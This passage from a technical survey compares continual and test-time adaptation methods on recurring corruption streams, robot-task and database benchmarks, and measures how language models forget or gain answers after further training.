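| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 → 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 → 20 | ImageNet-C, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 → 43.5 | 82.0 → 82.0 | 82.0 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 → 89.3 | 98.6 → 99.7 | 99.5 |
| EATA | 81.6 → 89.4 | 60.4 → 99.0 | 89.0 |
| MECTA | 72.2 → 88.8 | 77.2 → 90.8 | 89.0 |
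| RoTTA | 24.6 → 70.3 | 68.3 → 99.6 | 87.9 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 → 18.0 | 63.6 → 99.9 | 84.4 |
| ROID | 72.7 → 72.7 | 62.7 → 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Periodic reset (RDumb) | 31.1 → 32.4 | 72.2 → 73.1 | 72.8 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 → 23.0 | 65.3 → 60.2 | 60.5 |

RoTTA, which combines an averaged teacher with a small memory of recent images, started well on both datasets. On ImageNet-C its error fell to 61.8% by the third visit, but then rose to 99.6%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

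The change in error since the first visit is analogous to the accuracy drop in streams with labels, and the comparison with the unadapted model is analogous to the transfer score. The two measures can disagree here too. On CIFAR-10-C, ROID's error was the same on the first and last visits, but 29 points higher than the unadapted model's. RoTTA's error on the fifth visit was 38.2%, much higher than on the first but still lower than the unadapted model's.

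The average over the stream hides most of this. EATA and MECTA both averaged 89.0% error on ImageNet-C, but EATA beat the unadapted model for five visits before it collapsed, while MECTA beat it only on the first visit and then levelled off near 91%. Stopping early can be just as misleading. TRIBE averaged 70.8% error over its first ten visits, well below the unadapted model's error, but was at 96.5% two visits later.

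Some failures in the table have causes other than returning corruptions. CoTTA did far worse than the unadapted model on the first visit, before any corruption had come back, probably because a few classes dominated the batches. In the paper that introduced CoTTA, repeating the corruptions ten times revealed no problem, but the classes came in random order. The order of the corruptions matters much less, since RoTTA still collapsed when Hoang and colleagues reshuffled them before every visit.

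PeTTA builds on RoTTA. It measures how far the network's features for each class have moved from those of the original model. As the distance grows, PeTTA slows the teacher's updates and pulls the weights back more strongly. It also penalizes predictions that differ from the original model's. Without these additions, average error on ImageNet-C was 93.4%. The penalty on predictions alone reduced it to 68.1%, and the full method reduced it to 60.5%. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the original kind of data, which may not be available after deployment.

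Every visit also reuses the same test images, so some of PeTTA's improvement may come from adapting to those images rather than to the corruptions. *IMSE* (2026) avoids this by splitting each ImageNet-C corruption into ten non-overlapping sets of 5,000 images, one for each round. Its method's accuracy stayed stable over the ten rounds.

### Long streams and periodic resets

Restoring the original weights at regular intervals can also prevent collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which are streams of 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions. Over the stream, one fades as the other grows, and the mixture is adjusted to keep the unadapted model's accuracy roughly constant. CCC has no fixed cycle, so it tests long-term stability more than how a model handles a particular corruption when it returns.

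The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine runs at each difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed normalization only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a pull towards the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

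ETA minimizes entropy but skips unreliable and repetitive images. On an older stream a tenth as long, it reached 43.8% accuracy and showed no sign of collapse. RDumb is ETA with a reset every 1,000 updates, and it beat every other method. The resets lose little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then slowly declined.

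Results in later papers conflict on whether PeTTA or resetting works better on CCC. Hoang and colleagues report an average error of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. At the same level of difficulty, Sójka and colleagues found an accuracy of 13.4% for PeTTA, below the unadapted model, and 37.0% for RDumb. Different reset intervals may explain part of the reversal. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset after 1,000 batches of 64. If that description is accurate, Hoang and colleagues' version made only about 16 updates between resets, far too few for ETA to reach its best accuracy. The reset interval can't explain why PeTTA itself did so much worse in the later test, but differences in class order might.

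### Recurring streams since 2025

Resetting a model discards what it has learned about a corruption, even if that corruption is about to return. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) gives the example of a car that adapts to night driving, resets during the day and has to adapt again the next night. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) measured how much resetting lowers accuracy. They took the four ImageNet-C corruptions that were hardest for the unadapted model and repeated them 20 times. They did the same with four picture styles from a version of DomainNet, which includes sketches and paintings. These figures are accuracies in percent.

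| Method | Four corruptions, visit 1 → 20 | Four picture styles, visit 1 → 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.1 → 3.1 | 32.5 → 32.5 |
| CoTTA | 18.8 → 37.2 | 41.8 → 40.6 |
| ETA | 30.6 → 35.8 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| RoTTA | 12.5 → 13.0 | 39.9 → 34.3 |
| ROID | 35.3 → 38.0 | 46.0 → 46.2 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 35.6 → 35.8 | 46.1 → 45.6 |
| ROID with selective resets (ASR) | 35.7 → 43.0 | 46.1 → 46.3 |

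On the four corruptions, most methods were more accurate on the last visit than on the first, and CoTTA's accuracy nearly doubled. Training on unlabelled images can therefore help when a corruption returns. Periodic resets prevented almost all of ROID's improvement. But on the picture styles, ETA and RoTTA lost more than five points. Lim and colleagues suggest that predictions may concentrate on a few classes more easily when there are only 109.

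Comparing only the first and last visits can still hide changes in between. RoTTA's accuracy on the four corruptions was 12.5% on the first visit and 13.0% on the last, but it averaged 17.6% over all 20 visits, so it must have risen considerably and then fallen back. Plotting accuracy at each visit would show this rise and fall, which neither the average nor the two endpoints can show alone.

ASR, Lim and colleagues' own method, resets only when the model seems close to collapse. It averages the network's raw outputs over a batch, converts them to probabilities and measures how concentrated these are on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, with more layers reset for a larger excess. A penalty also pulls important weights back towards their values from earlier in the stream. The 7-point gain over 20 visits suggests that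 a model can avoid collapse without losing everything it has learned.

Sójka and colleagues took the simpler approach of freezing the teacher at its original weights. The student still learns, because it is trained to make consistent predictions on altered copies of the images. They ran the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions once and then 20 times over, using only CoTTA's training objective. Accuracy with an averaged teacher was 27.3% on the single pass and 7.9% over the 20 passes, compared with 28.8% and 31.3% with a frozen teacher.

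They then froze the teacher in four complete methods, on five long benchmarks and with two batch sizes. The original methods ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 combinations, compared with three for the versions with a frozen teacher. But freezing limits how far a model can adapt. With batches of 64, the complete CoTTA method averaged 52.8% on the long ImageNet-C stream with its usual teacher and only 35.4% with a frozen one. Which teacher works better can also depend on the length of the test. With β raised to 0.9999, CoTTA's averaged teacher beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100.

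In *One Pool Is Not Enough*, Tseng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead changed the memory of recent images that PeTTA trains on. They sorted the stored images into up to five groups by colour and contrast, and drew equally from each group for every update. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, error under Hoang and colleagues' protocol fell from 33.8% in the first round to 32.5% in the twentieth. PeTTA without the groups started at 35.8% and averaged 35.1%.

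Even Tent can look safe on a short stream. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran it on 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C, with Gaussian noise and motion blur each returning after 160 batches of other corruptions. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on the noise and stayed near 86.6% on the blur. Recomputed normalization, which keeps nothing between batches, scored the same on both visits, so the second visit was no easier than the first. Tent's earlier updates therefore probably caused the gain on noise. But 256 updates are about a ninth of one visit in Hoang and colleagues' protocol, too few to rule out a later collapse.

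### Clean images as a test of the first task

A classifier's first task in these experiments is to recognize clean images, and error on the corrupted stream doesn't show whether it still can. *AcTTA* (2026) tests this by returning to clean images after each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-100-C. Tent's error on clean images rose from 26.7% after the first corruption to 48.4% after the last, which is higher than the 46.8% the unadapted model averaged on corrupted images. Tent still improved on the unadapted model by the usual measure, with an average error of 40.9% on the corrupted images.

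The average also hides that Tent's error was 25 points lower than the unadapted model's on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, but 15 points higher on the last, JPEG compression. Recomputed normalization kept clean error between 27% and 28% throughout, and its average error on the corrupted images was 39.6%, slightly lower than Tent's. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also reports clean-image error, but only after all 15 corruptions, so its results cannot show when the loss began.

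Sójka and colleagues track the share of corrupted images that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. In most of their experiments with averaged teachers, this share rose over the stream. For CoTTA on ImageNet-C, it kept rising, but the method still had the highest overall accuracy they measured there because it gained more correct answers than it lost.

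## Acting agents: robot tasks repeated and a database with a changed schema

An agent gathers its own data by acting, so a bad start on a returning task can also leave it with poor data to learn from, whereas a classifier receives the same images however badly it performs. Two benchmarks measure how much agents gain from what they learned earlier. One trains a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and then on the same ten again. The other gives a language-model agent forty questions about a database whose structure changes halfway through. Both compare the agent with one that lacks the earlier experience.

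### Ten robot tasks, run twice

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021) uses ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, including hammering, closing a faucet, placing an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg. The agent receives the positions of its gripper and the nearby objects instead of images, and trains on each task for a million steps. The main sequence, CW20, runs the ten tasks twice in the same order, so each task returns after nine others.

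The return task is identical to the original, although the objects start in random positions in every episode. The benchmark is meant to contain tasks that can help one another, so the nine tasks in between are not unrelated distractors like those in CTrL. As in CTrL, the agent receives its position in the sequence and a new output layer for each position, even when a task repeats.

Wołczyk and colleagues measure forward transfer by speed of learning, unlike the accuracy-based versions used for digits. Let A be the agent's mean success rate over the million training steps, which is the area under its learning curve, and let A₀ be the same figure for a fresh agent that trains on this task alone. Then

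forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose the fresh agent fails for 500,000 steps and then succeeds 80% of the time, so A₀ = 0.4. If an agent with earlier training reaches 80% after 250,000 steps, A = 0.6 and forward transfer is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

The score cannot exceed 1, but it has no fixed lower limit. An agent that learns nothing scores −A₀/(1 − A₀), which is −0.25 if A₀ is 0.2 and −3 if A₀ is 0.75. One method seems to have learned nothing on either visit to the pushing task or the shelf task, scoring −2.92 both times on pushing and −0.24 both times on the shelf task. Failing at the easy pushing task therefore lowered its average about twelve times as much as failing at the hard shelf task, so a few easy tasks can dominate the average.

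### The second pass was slower

The table gives results for six methods on CW20. L2 works like EWC but protects all weights equally. PackNet reserves 5% of the weights for each task and freezes them afterwards. A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation, and Perfect Memory keeps all past experience and continues to train on it. Forgetting here is how far success falls from its level just after training, averaged over all 20 tasks, so the first column is the sum of the next two.

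| Method | Success just after training | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

PackNet is the only method that both retains old tasks and learns new ones faster than a fresh agent. Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize final success, which may have favoured settings that strongly protect old tasks over those that learn new ones quickly.

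No method learned faster on average the second time through. Fine-tuning's forward transfer fell from 0.32 on the first ten tasks to 0.08 when they were repeated, so it still learned slightly faster than an agent trained from scratch, but more slowly than it had the first time. PackNet's fell from 0.21 to 0.17. EWC's fell from about 0.02 to −0.39. It had forgotten very little when tested with its old output layers, but with new ones it relearned the same tasks much more slowly than an agent trained from scratch.

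PackNet's average obscures differences between tasks. It learned five of the ten tasks slightly faster on the second visit, but was much slower on three from the second half of the sequence. Its score on the last task, unplugging a peg, fell from 0.80 to 0.46. By then 95% of its weights were frozen, including some that already held a solution to that task, and it could train only the remaining 5%.

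The test procedure accounts for some of the slowness. Whenever the task changes, the agent discards its stored experience and takes 10,000 random actions. To measure the effect, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the same task twice in a row. Forward transfer averaged only 0.38 and was about zero on two of the pushing tasks. Giving the agent a single output layer for both visits made no difference. Keeping the stored experience as well raised the average to 0.58, and skipping the random actions instead raised it to 0.61.

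These runs include a control that CTrL lacks, in which the first task returns with no distractors. Under the standard procedure, fine-tuning scored 0.38 when the task returned immediately and 0.08 when it returned after nine others. The difference of 0.30 estimates the damage done by the intervening tasks better than the 0.08 alone. But fine-tuning also scored 0.32 on the first pass, before it had seen any of the tasks, so much of the 0.38 may reflect skills the tasks share rather than memory of a particular task.

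A single intervening task can remove the benefit of earlier training. In one three-task sequence, training on only the first task gave a forward transfer of 0.20 on the third. With the second task in between, forward transfer under fine-tuning was −0.14, and PackNet did no better.

Differences of about 0.1 on a single task mean little. On the first task of the stream, no method has trained on an earlier task, so forward transfer should be zero, but fine-tuning scored 0.13, Perfect Memory 0.43 and PackNet −0.49. Chance explains part of this. The rest comes from changes the methods make to training, such as the larger batches that Perfect Memory uses. The fresh agent is trained without these changes, so their effects appear in the score as transfer.

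### Changing what the agent sees

Continual World never alters a task's inputs, but *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) does, in sequences of tasks built with the shooting game Doom. In one sequence of eight tasks, the agent always has to find and shoot enemies, but the enemies change, as do the colours and textures of the surroundings. One task also adds obstacles that block the agent's way, so the changes are not purely visual. In a second sequence the goals change too, and some of them conflict, with one task rewarding the agent for hunting enemies and another for hiding from them.

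Each cell gives average performance, forgetting and area-based forward transfer.

| Method | Mainly appearance changes | Goals change too |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.45 / 0.75 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.23 |
| PackNet | 0.91 / −0.01 / 0.19 | 0.82 / −0.01 / 0.25 |
| L2 | 0.87 / −0.03 / 0.07 | 0.71 / −0.04 / −0.32 |
| EWC | 0.76 / −0.04 / −0.55 | 0.65 / 0.05 / −0.38 |

The fine-tuned agent forgot more in the sequence where only the scenery changed than in the one where the goals changed. The agent trained with EWC again kept its old skills but learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh agent.

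The printed formula for average performance covers the whole run, including the time before each task begins. Under it, an agent that scored 0 on each task until it began training on it, and 1 from then on, would average only 0.56. PackNet's 0.82 with changing goals is therefore almost certainly its performance at the end of the stream. The forward transfer score leaves out the first task, so it doesn't credit transfer to an agent with no history.

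Tomilin and colleagues also trained an agent with no protection against forgetting on four of the tasks with different goals, repeating the set ten times. The agent regained its best performance in every round, in about the same number of steps each time, so repetition apparently did not make relearning faster. It did not reduce the agent's ability to learn either, although it seems to have done so in Continual World.

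### When forward and backward stop making sense

If five tasks repeat in a cycle, the fifth comes after the first and also before it. Suppose training on task 5 improves task 1. This is backward transfer to the last visit and forward transfer to the next one. For this reason Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, who ran three sequences of five tasks four times each, stopped separating the two. Their "final transfer" from training task j to test task i is

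[return on i after training on j − return on i just before] / largest return on i,

where the return is the total reward in an episode. "Worst transfer" replaces the first term with the lowest return on task i during training on j, to catch losses that the agent makes good before training ends. They multiply both scores by ten.

Final transfer and worst transfer can differ sharply. In a sequence of small mazes with added darkness, monsters and traps, PackNet's training on the fifth task had an average final transfer of 0.04 but a worst transfer of −0.31, so comparing only the start and end of training would suggest it did almost no harm.

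Another weakness of final transfer is that gains and losses cancel when it is averaged over whole cycles. An agent's return on task 1 might rise from 0 to 0.9, fall to 0.2 during the other tasks, and recover to 0.9 in each later cycle. If the run stops just after a recovery, the changes add up to 0.9, the same as for an agent that learned the task once and kept it. The maze results show this cancellation. Poole and colleagues tested DQN, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and double DQN, a version less prone to overestimating it. The final transfer scores for the five training tasks add up to 2.14 for DQN and 2.16 for double DQN, but the average returns on the first task over the whole run were 0.69 and 0.89.

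These averages also include each task's effect on itself, so they mix ordinary learning with transfer. That effect can be negative. DQN got worse at task 1 while training on it at the start of the second cycle, probably because its stored experience still came from task 5. Keeping old experience helped the robot arm when the same task was repeated immediately, but here it seems to have hurt performance.

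Poole and colleagues propose a method that stores reward estimates for situations from every task and updates them whenever the task is repeated. The method reached an average return of 0.94 on the first maze task, with almost no temporary losses.

### Forty questions and a database migration

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents built on language models whose weights stay fixed, so they can learn only through the text they carry from one problem to the next. The simplest system keeps the full history in the model's input. Others keep a notepad, extract facts and retrieve the relevant ones (Mem0), or maintain a set of written lessons (ACE). The database stream is the clearest test of changed conditions among the benchmark's six streams.

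The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. It doesn't know how the database is organized and must learn this by running queries, at most 15 per question. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries used before answering, and a wrong answer scores zero. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. An agent that remembers such details can answer later questions with fewer queries.

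After question 20, a migration changes the database. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which uses the same stream, describes the migration as unannounced. It adds a column with updated prices to Electronics and keeps the old column. It also renames one table of product attributes to mark it as outdated, removes some of its rows, and adds a new table to replace it. Finally, it removes some review dates from their old column, leaving only a separate year and month.

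The schema change makes some of what the agent learned wrong, so it is more than an input perturbation. A query on the old price column still runs and returns a plausible number, without an error message to warn the agent. Remembering the old schema perfectly could therefore make the agent's answers worse.

For each question, gain is the agent's reward with its history minus the same system's reward without any history. Normalized gain is the average gain divided by the room for improvement, which is the highest possible reward minus the average reward without history. The table gives totals over the 40 questions. Its no-history column and percentages were calculated from the published rewards and gains.

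| System and model | With history | Without history | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 44% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 17.2 | 4.3 | 12.9 | 36% |
| Full history, Opus 4.7 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 28% |
| Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 25% |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 24% |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 11% |
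| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 7% |

Every system did better with its history. Over all six streams, Sonnet 4.6 with the full history had the highest normalized gain, at 25.4%, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach beats dedicated memory systems. On the database, however, Mem0 did better than the full history with the same model. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

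Small differences in gain are unreliable. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with its history but only once without it, as the baseline. They report the same margins of error for gain as for reward, so the margins leave out chance variation in the baseline. Across the systems that use GPT-5.4, the baseline total ranged from 3.5 to 6.0.

The totals also combine the questions before and after the migration. A separate "stability" score is meant to measure what carries over, using the gain on the first question after each change of conditions. It counts the start of the stream as a change too, so the database score uses questions 1 and 21. No history precedes question 1, so only question 21 can be used to measure how well old knowledge survived the migration. *Grounding Agent Memory* mentions a 30-question version without a migration, which could serve as a partial control. Two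 results on "the database stream" may therefore come from different versions.

In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) examined what agents had stored. They froze each system's notes after question 30, removed one statement at a time, and compared scores on the last ten questions with and without it. The share of statements whose presence reliably lowered the score was 11.7% with Mem0, 20.2% with ACE and 32.7% with the worst of the four systems. Some of these statements were outdated facts, and others were lessons that didn't fit the later questions or relied on information the agent no longer had.

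However, their paper is not an independent check on the original results. Its database scores for GPT-5.4 with full history, Mem0 and ACE match those of Asawa and colleagues almost exactly, so they probably come from the same runs.

### The stream that does return

The database never goes back to its original form. Of the six streams, only the poker one is designed to bring back an earlier condition. (In a sales forecasting stream the visible store also comes round again, but with a later year's figures.) The agent plays 120 hands against opponents that follow fixed rules:

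| Hands | Opponent |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | calls every bet |
| 21–50 | plays loosely and aggressively |
| 51–60 | calls every bet (return) |
| 61–95 | folds unless its cards are strong |
| 96–120 | plays loosely and aggressively (return) |

History helped much less here than on the database. Five of the twelve systems earned less with their history than without it. Claude Code gained the most from history, 58.5 big blinds (the standard forced bet) over the 120 hands, with a standard error of 29.4. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 earned 201.6 big blinds less with history than without it.

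Reward alone doesn't show whether an agent benefited from its history. In Huang and Ma's experiments, all six methods using Gemini 3 Flash won money at poker, but each won less than the model did without any history. With MiniMax-M3, all six methods gained from their history, though most won less than the best Gemini agents.

These are totals for all five stages, so they don't show whether agents exploited an opponent better when it returned. Testing that would require comparing agents with and without history on hands 51–60 alone, which is possible because the cards are fixed in advance. Even a clear gain from history could come from general experience of the game. Ruling that out would require a further comparison with an agent that had played hands 21–50 but not the first 20.

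### Two kinds of agent without a history

The normalized gain has the same form as Continual World's forward transfer, and Asawa and colleagues cite that benchmark as a precedent. The gain uses the reward in place of the success rate and the highest possible reward in place of the maximum of 1. However, it has a single denominator for a whole stream, so failing one easy question cannot dominate the result as failing one easy robot task can.

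The larger difference is in the agent used for comparison. In Continual World, that agent has seen no earlier tasks but trains on the current one for a million steps. In Continual Learning Bench, it starts afresh at every question, so it carries over nothing about the database from one question to the next. Gain therefore includes learning within the current conditions as well as transfer from earlier ones.

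After the migration, the gain over an agent with no history and the transfer from the first 20 questions can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent with no history averages 0.20 on questions 21 to 40, an agent with its full history averages 0.45, and an agent that starts afresh at question 21 and remembers everything from then on averages 0.50. The gain is +0.25, but remembering the first 20 questions lowers the average by 0.05. Measuring that loss requires the third agent, which corresponds to the fresh robot arm.

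### When faster learning and better final results disagree

A score based on the learning curve depends on how early an agent performs well, while the transfer score used in CTrL depends only on its final performance. The fresh agent from the earlier example fails for 500,000 steps and then succeeds 80% of the time, and those early failures affect the first score but not the second.

| Agent with earlier training | Area-based transfer | Final success minus fresh agent's |
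|---|---|---|
| reaches 80% after 250,000 steps | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| reaches 60% after 100,000 steps, then stalls | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| reaches 100% after 700,000 steps | −0.17 | +0.20 |

The first case is likely whenever training is long enough for both agents to reach their performance limit. The second can arise when previously learned behavior gives an agent a quick start but is hard to improve on. The third can arise when an agent must unlearn part of what it learned before it can use the rest.

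Area-based transfer also depends on how long training runs. If the first agent in the table and the fresh one both trained for ten million steps instead of one million, their mean success rates would be 0.78 and 0.76, and forward transfer would shrink from 0.33 to 0.08. In both cases the agent would save 250,000 steps, which is a relearning savings of 50%.

On CW20, ranking the six methods by success just after training gives nearly the same order as ranking them by forward transfer. Only PackNet and fine-tuning, which are almost tied on both measures, change places. Many of the weaker methods' low scores come from tasks they never learned within the million steps, which lowers both measures. The measures are more likely to diverge on tasks that every method can eventually learn.

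## Language models after further training: counting answers lost and gained

The agents in the database and poker streams learned without changing the language model's weights, but developers train most language models in several stages that each change them. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, and further training teaches it to write code, follow instructions or reason step by step. Here the first task is everything the model learned in pretraining. The later stages don't return to it, so testing a model before and after a stage measures retention.

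In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models in this way on about 100 tests. They looked at individual questions instead of average accuracy. A question counts as forgetting if the model got it right before the training and wrong after, and as backward transfer if the reverse happened. They argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of pretrained knowledge because one fact can't replace another; for example, learning who one US president was doesn't make up for forgetting a different one.

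### Losses that cancel out

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after further training, but loses 15 correct answers and gains 15 others. The usual backward transfer score, final accuracy minus earlier accuracy, is zero, even though the model lost a quarter of its original correct answers. With the same two accuracies, it could have lost anywhere from 0 to 40.

Harmon and colleagues divide by the total number of questions, so forgetting in this example is 15%. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, divide by the number of questions the model first had right, which gives 25%. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. After training, 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 points. In another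 experiment, a smaller model lost about 10% of the answers it had right, but its average accuracy on the same four tasks fell by only 2 points.

Paired counts like these are much older than language models. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) applies them to successive versions of a prompt and cites a 1947 statistics paper by McNemar.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can appear to forget an answer it never learned if it guesses right before further training and wrong afterward. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either has learned an answer or picks at random among the k options. Let a be the model's accuracy before further training and a′ its accuracy after.

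Guesses are wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so for every k − 1 wrong answers there should be one lucky one. Lucky guesses therefore make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the expected losses from luck:

(1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1).

The expected gains from luck come out the same. Harmon and colleagues subtract this amount from both counts and replace any negative result with zero. If the 100 questions in the example had four options each, the correction would be 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or 5.3%, and forgetting and backward transfer would both fall from 15% to 9.7%. (In the paper's own example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and forgetting from 10% to "about 6%" after correction, but the formula gives 8%.)

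Under the same assumption, the most a model can forget is the share of questions it originally answered correctly without guessing, which is (ka − 1)/(k − 1). *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a model that handles both images and text, and counts only about a third of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, as knowledge. A small drop on that test would therefore be weak evidence that the model retains what it learns.

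The correction for losses is too small when a model makes new guesses on the same questions each time. A model that knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60 among four options gets about 15 of the guesses right, for a score of 55. If it guesses again with its knowledge unchanged, three quarters of those 15 turn out wrong, so it loses about 11 answers. It also gains about 11, because a quarter of its 45 wrong guesses turn out right.

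The formula gives 0.45 × 0.45 / 3 = 0.0675, or 6.75 answers out of 100, leaving 4.5 false losses and 4.5 false gains. This correction is too small because the formula uses the overall 45% error rate for the 15 questions the model first guessed correctly. The model is still guessing on those questions, so its chance of missing each one later is 75%. If a model's knowledge stays the same, the formula removes only a share of the false losses equal to the share of questions the model guesses. For a model that knows 80 answers and guesses 20, it removes 0.75 of the 3.75 false losses.

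Real models probably don't make a new random guess every time. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested models with the answer options in different orders. Answers changed mostly when the model's two most likely options were close in probability, and a model could give the same wrong answer in every order. Harmon and colleagues' results for Intellect-2, a model that further training seems to have barely changed, also suggest that chance plays a smaller part than the assumption implies. Its starting model could answer an estimated 85% of science and technology questions without guessing. If it guessed randomly on the rest each time, about 2.4% false losses would remain after the correction, but the measured figure was 1.6%.

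As a check, Harmon and colleagues repeated the count using only questions on which two runs of each model agreed. In the example with 60 guesses, this would reduce the 11 false losses to about 2. The two measures were highly correlated across tests, so the correction probably ranks the tests well, but the amounts it gives could still be wrong.

### The cost of each stage

The models come mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and have 3 to 32 billion weights. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times. They call forgetting below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high. The table gives corrected percentages of all questions, averaged over the tests. The last column is the estimated share of answers the model knew before the training stage.

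| Stage | Model after training | Lost | Gained | Known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Continued pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 72.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
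| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 72.3 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
| Reasoning training, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning training, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| Reasoning training, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning training, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
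| Reasoning training, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |
| Reasoning training, much data | Intellect-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 | 79.0 |

In Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, losses and gains nearly cancel. They differ by only 0.6 points, but the losses equal about a fifth of the answers the base model got right. The balance also varies by category. The model lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% in "culture", while it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% in mathematics. The culture category consists of just two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general.

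Reasoning training brought the largest gains, especially on mathematics problems with no answer options, where QwQ gained 54.8%. Losses were largest after training on a narrow range of material. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's correct answers, while OpenThinker3, trained on a broader mixture, lost much less. These models also differ in starting point and amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

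The paper reports that larger models forget less, and the s1.1 results fit this. After continued pretraining on code, however, the losses do not fall steadily with size but are 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% as the models grow from 3 to 32 billion weights. The paper's text and a caption contradict each other on how size affects backward transfer after instruction tuning. In the tables, Qwen2.5's gains fall from 10.5% for the smallest model to 8.2% for the largest, but the coding models' gains show no clear trend.

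Harmon and colleagues conclude that further training doesn't necessarily cause catastrophic forgetting. Most of the losses in the table support this. But developers chose to release these models, probably after checking that they still did well on general tests. A model trained on a stream without such checks could forget more.

### Merging the old model with the new

Merging is meant to undo forgetting by averaging a model's weights from before and after training. A merge of OpenThinker 7B with the instruction-tuned model it came from, weighted 80% towards the older model, lost 3.6% of that model's answers and gained 4.6%. The same mixture with OpenThinker3 lost 26.0% and gained 2.2%. Many of this second merge's replies repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

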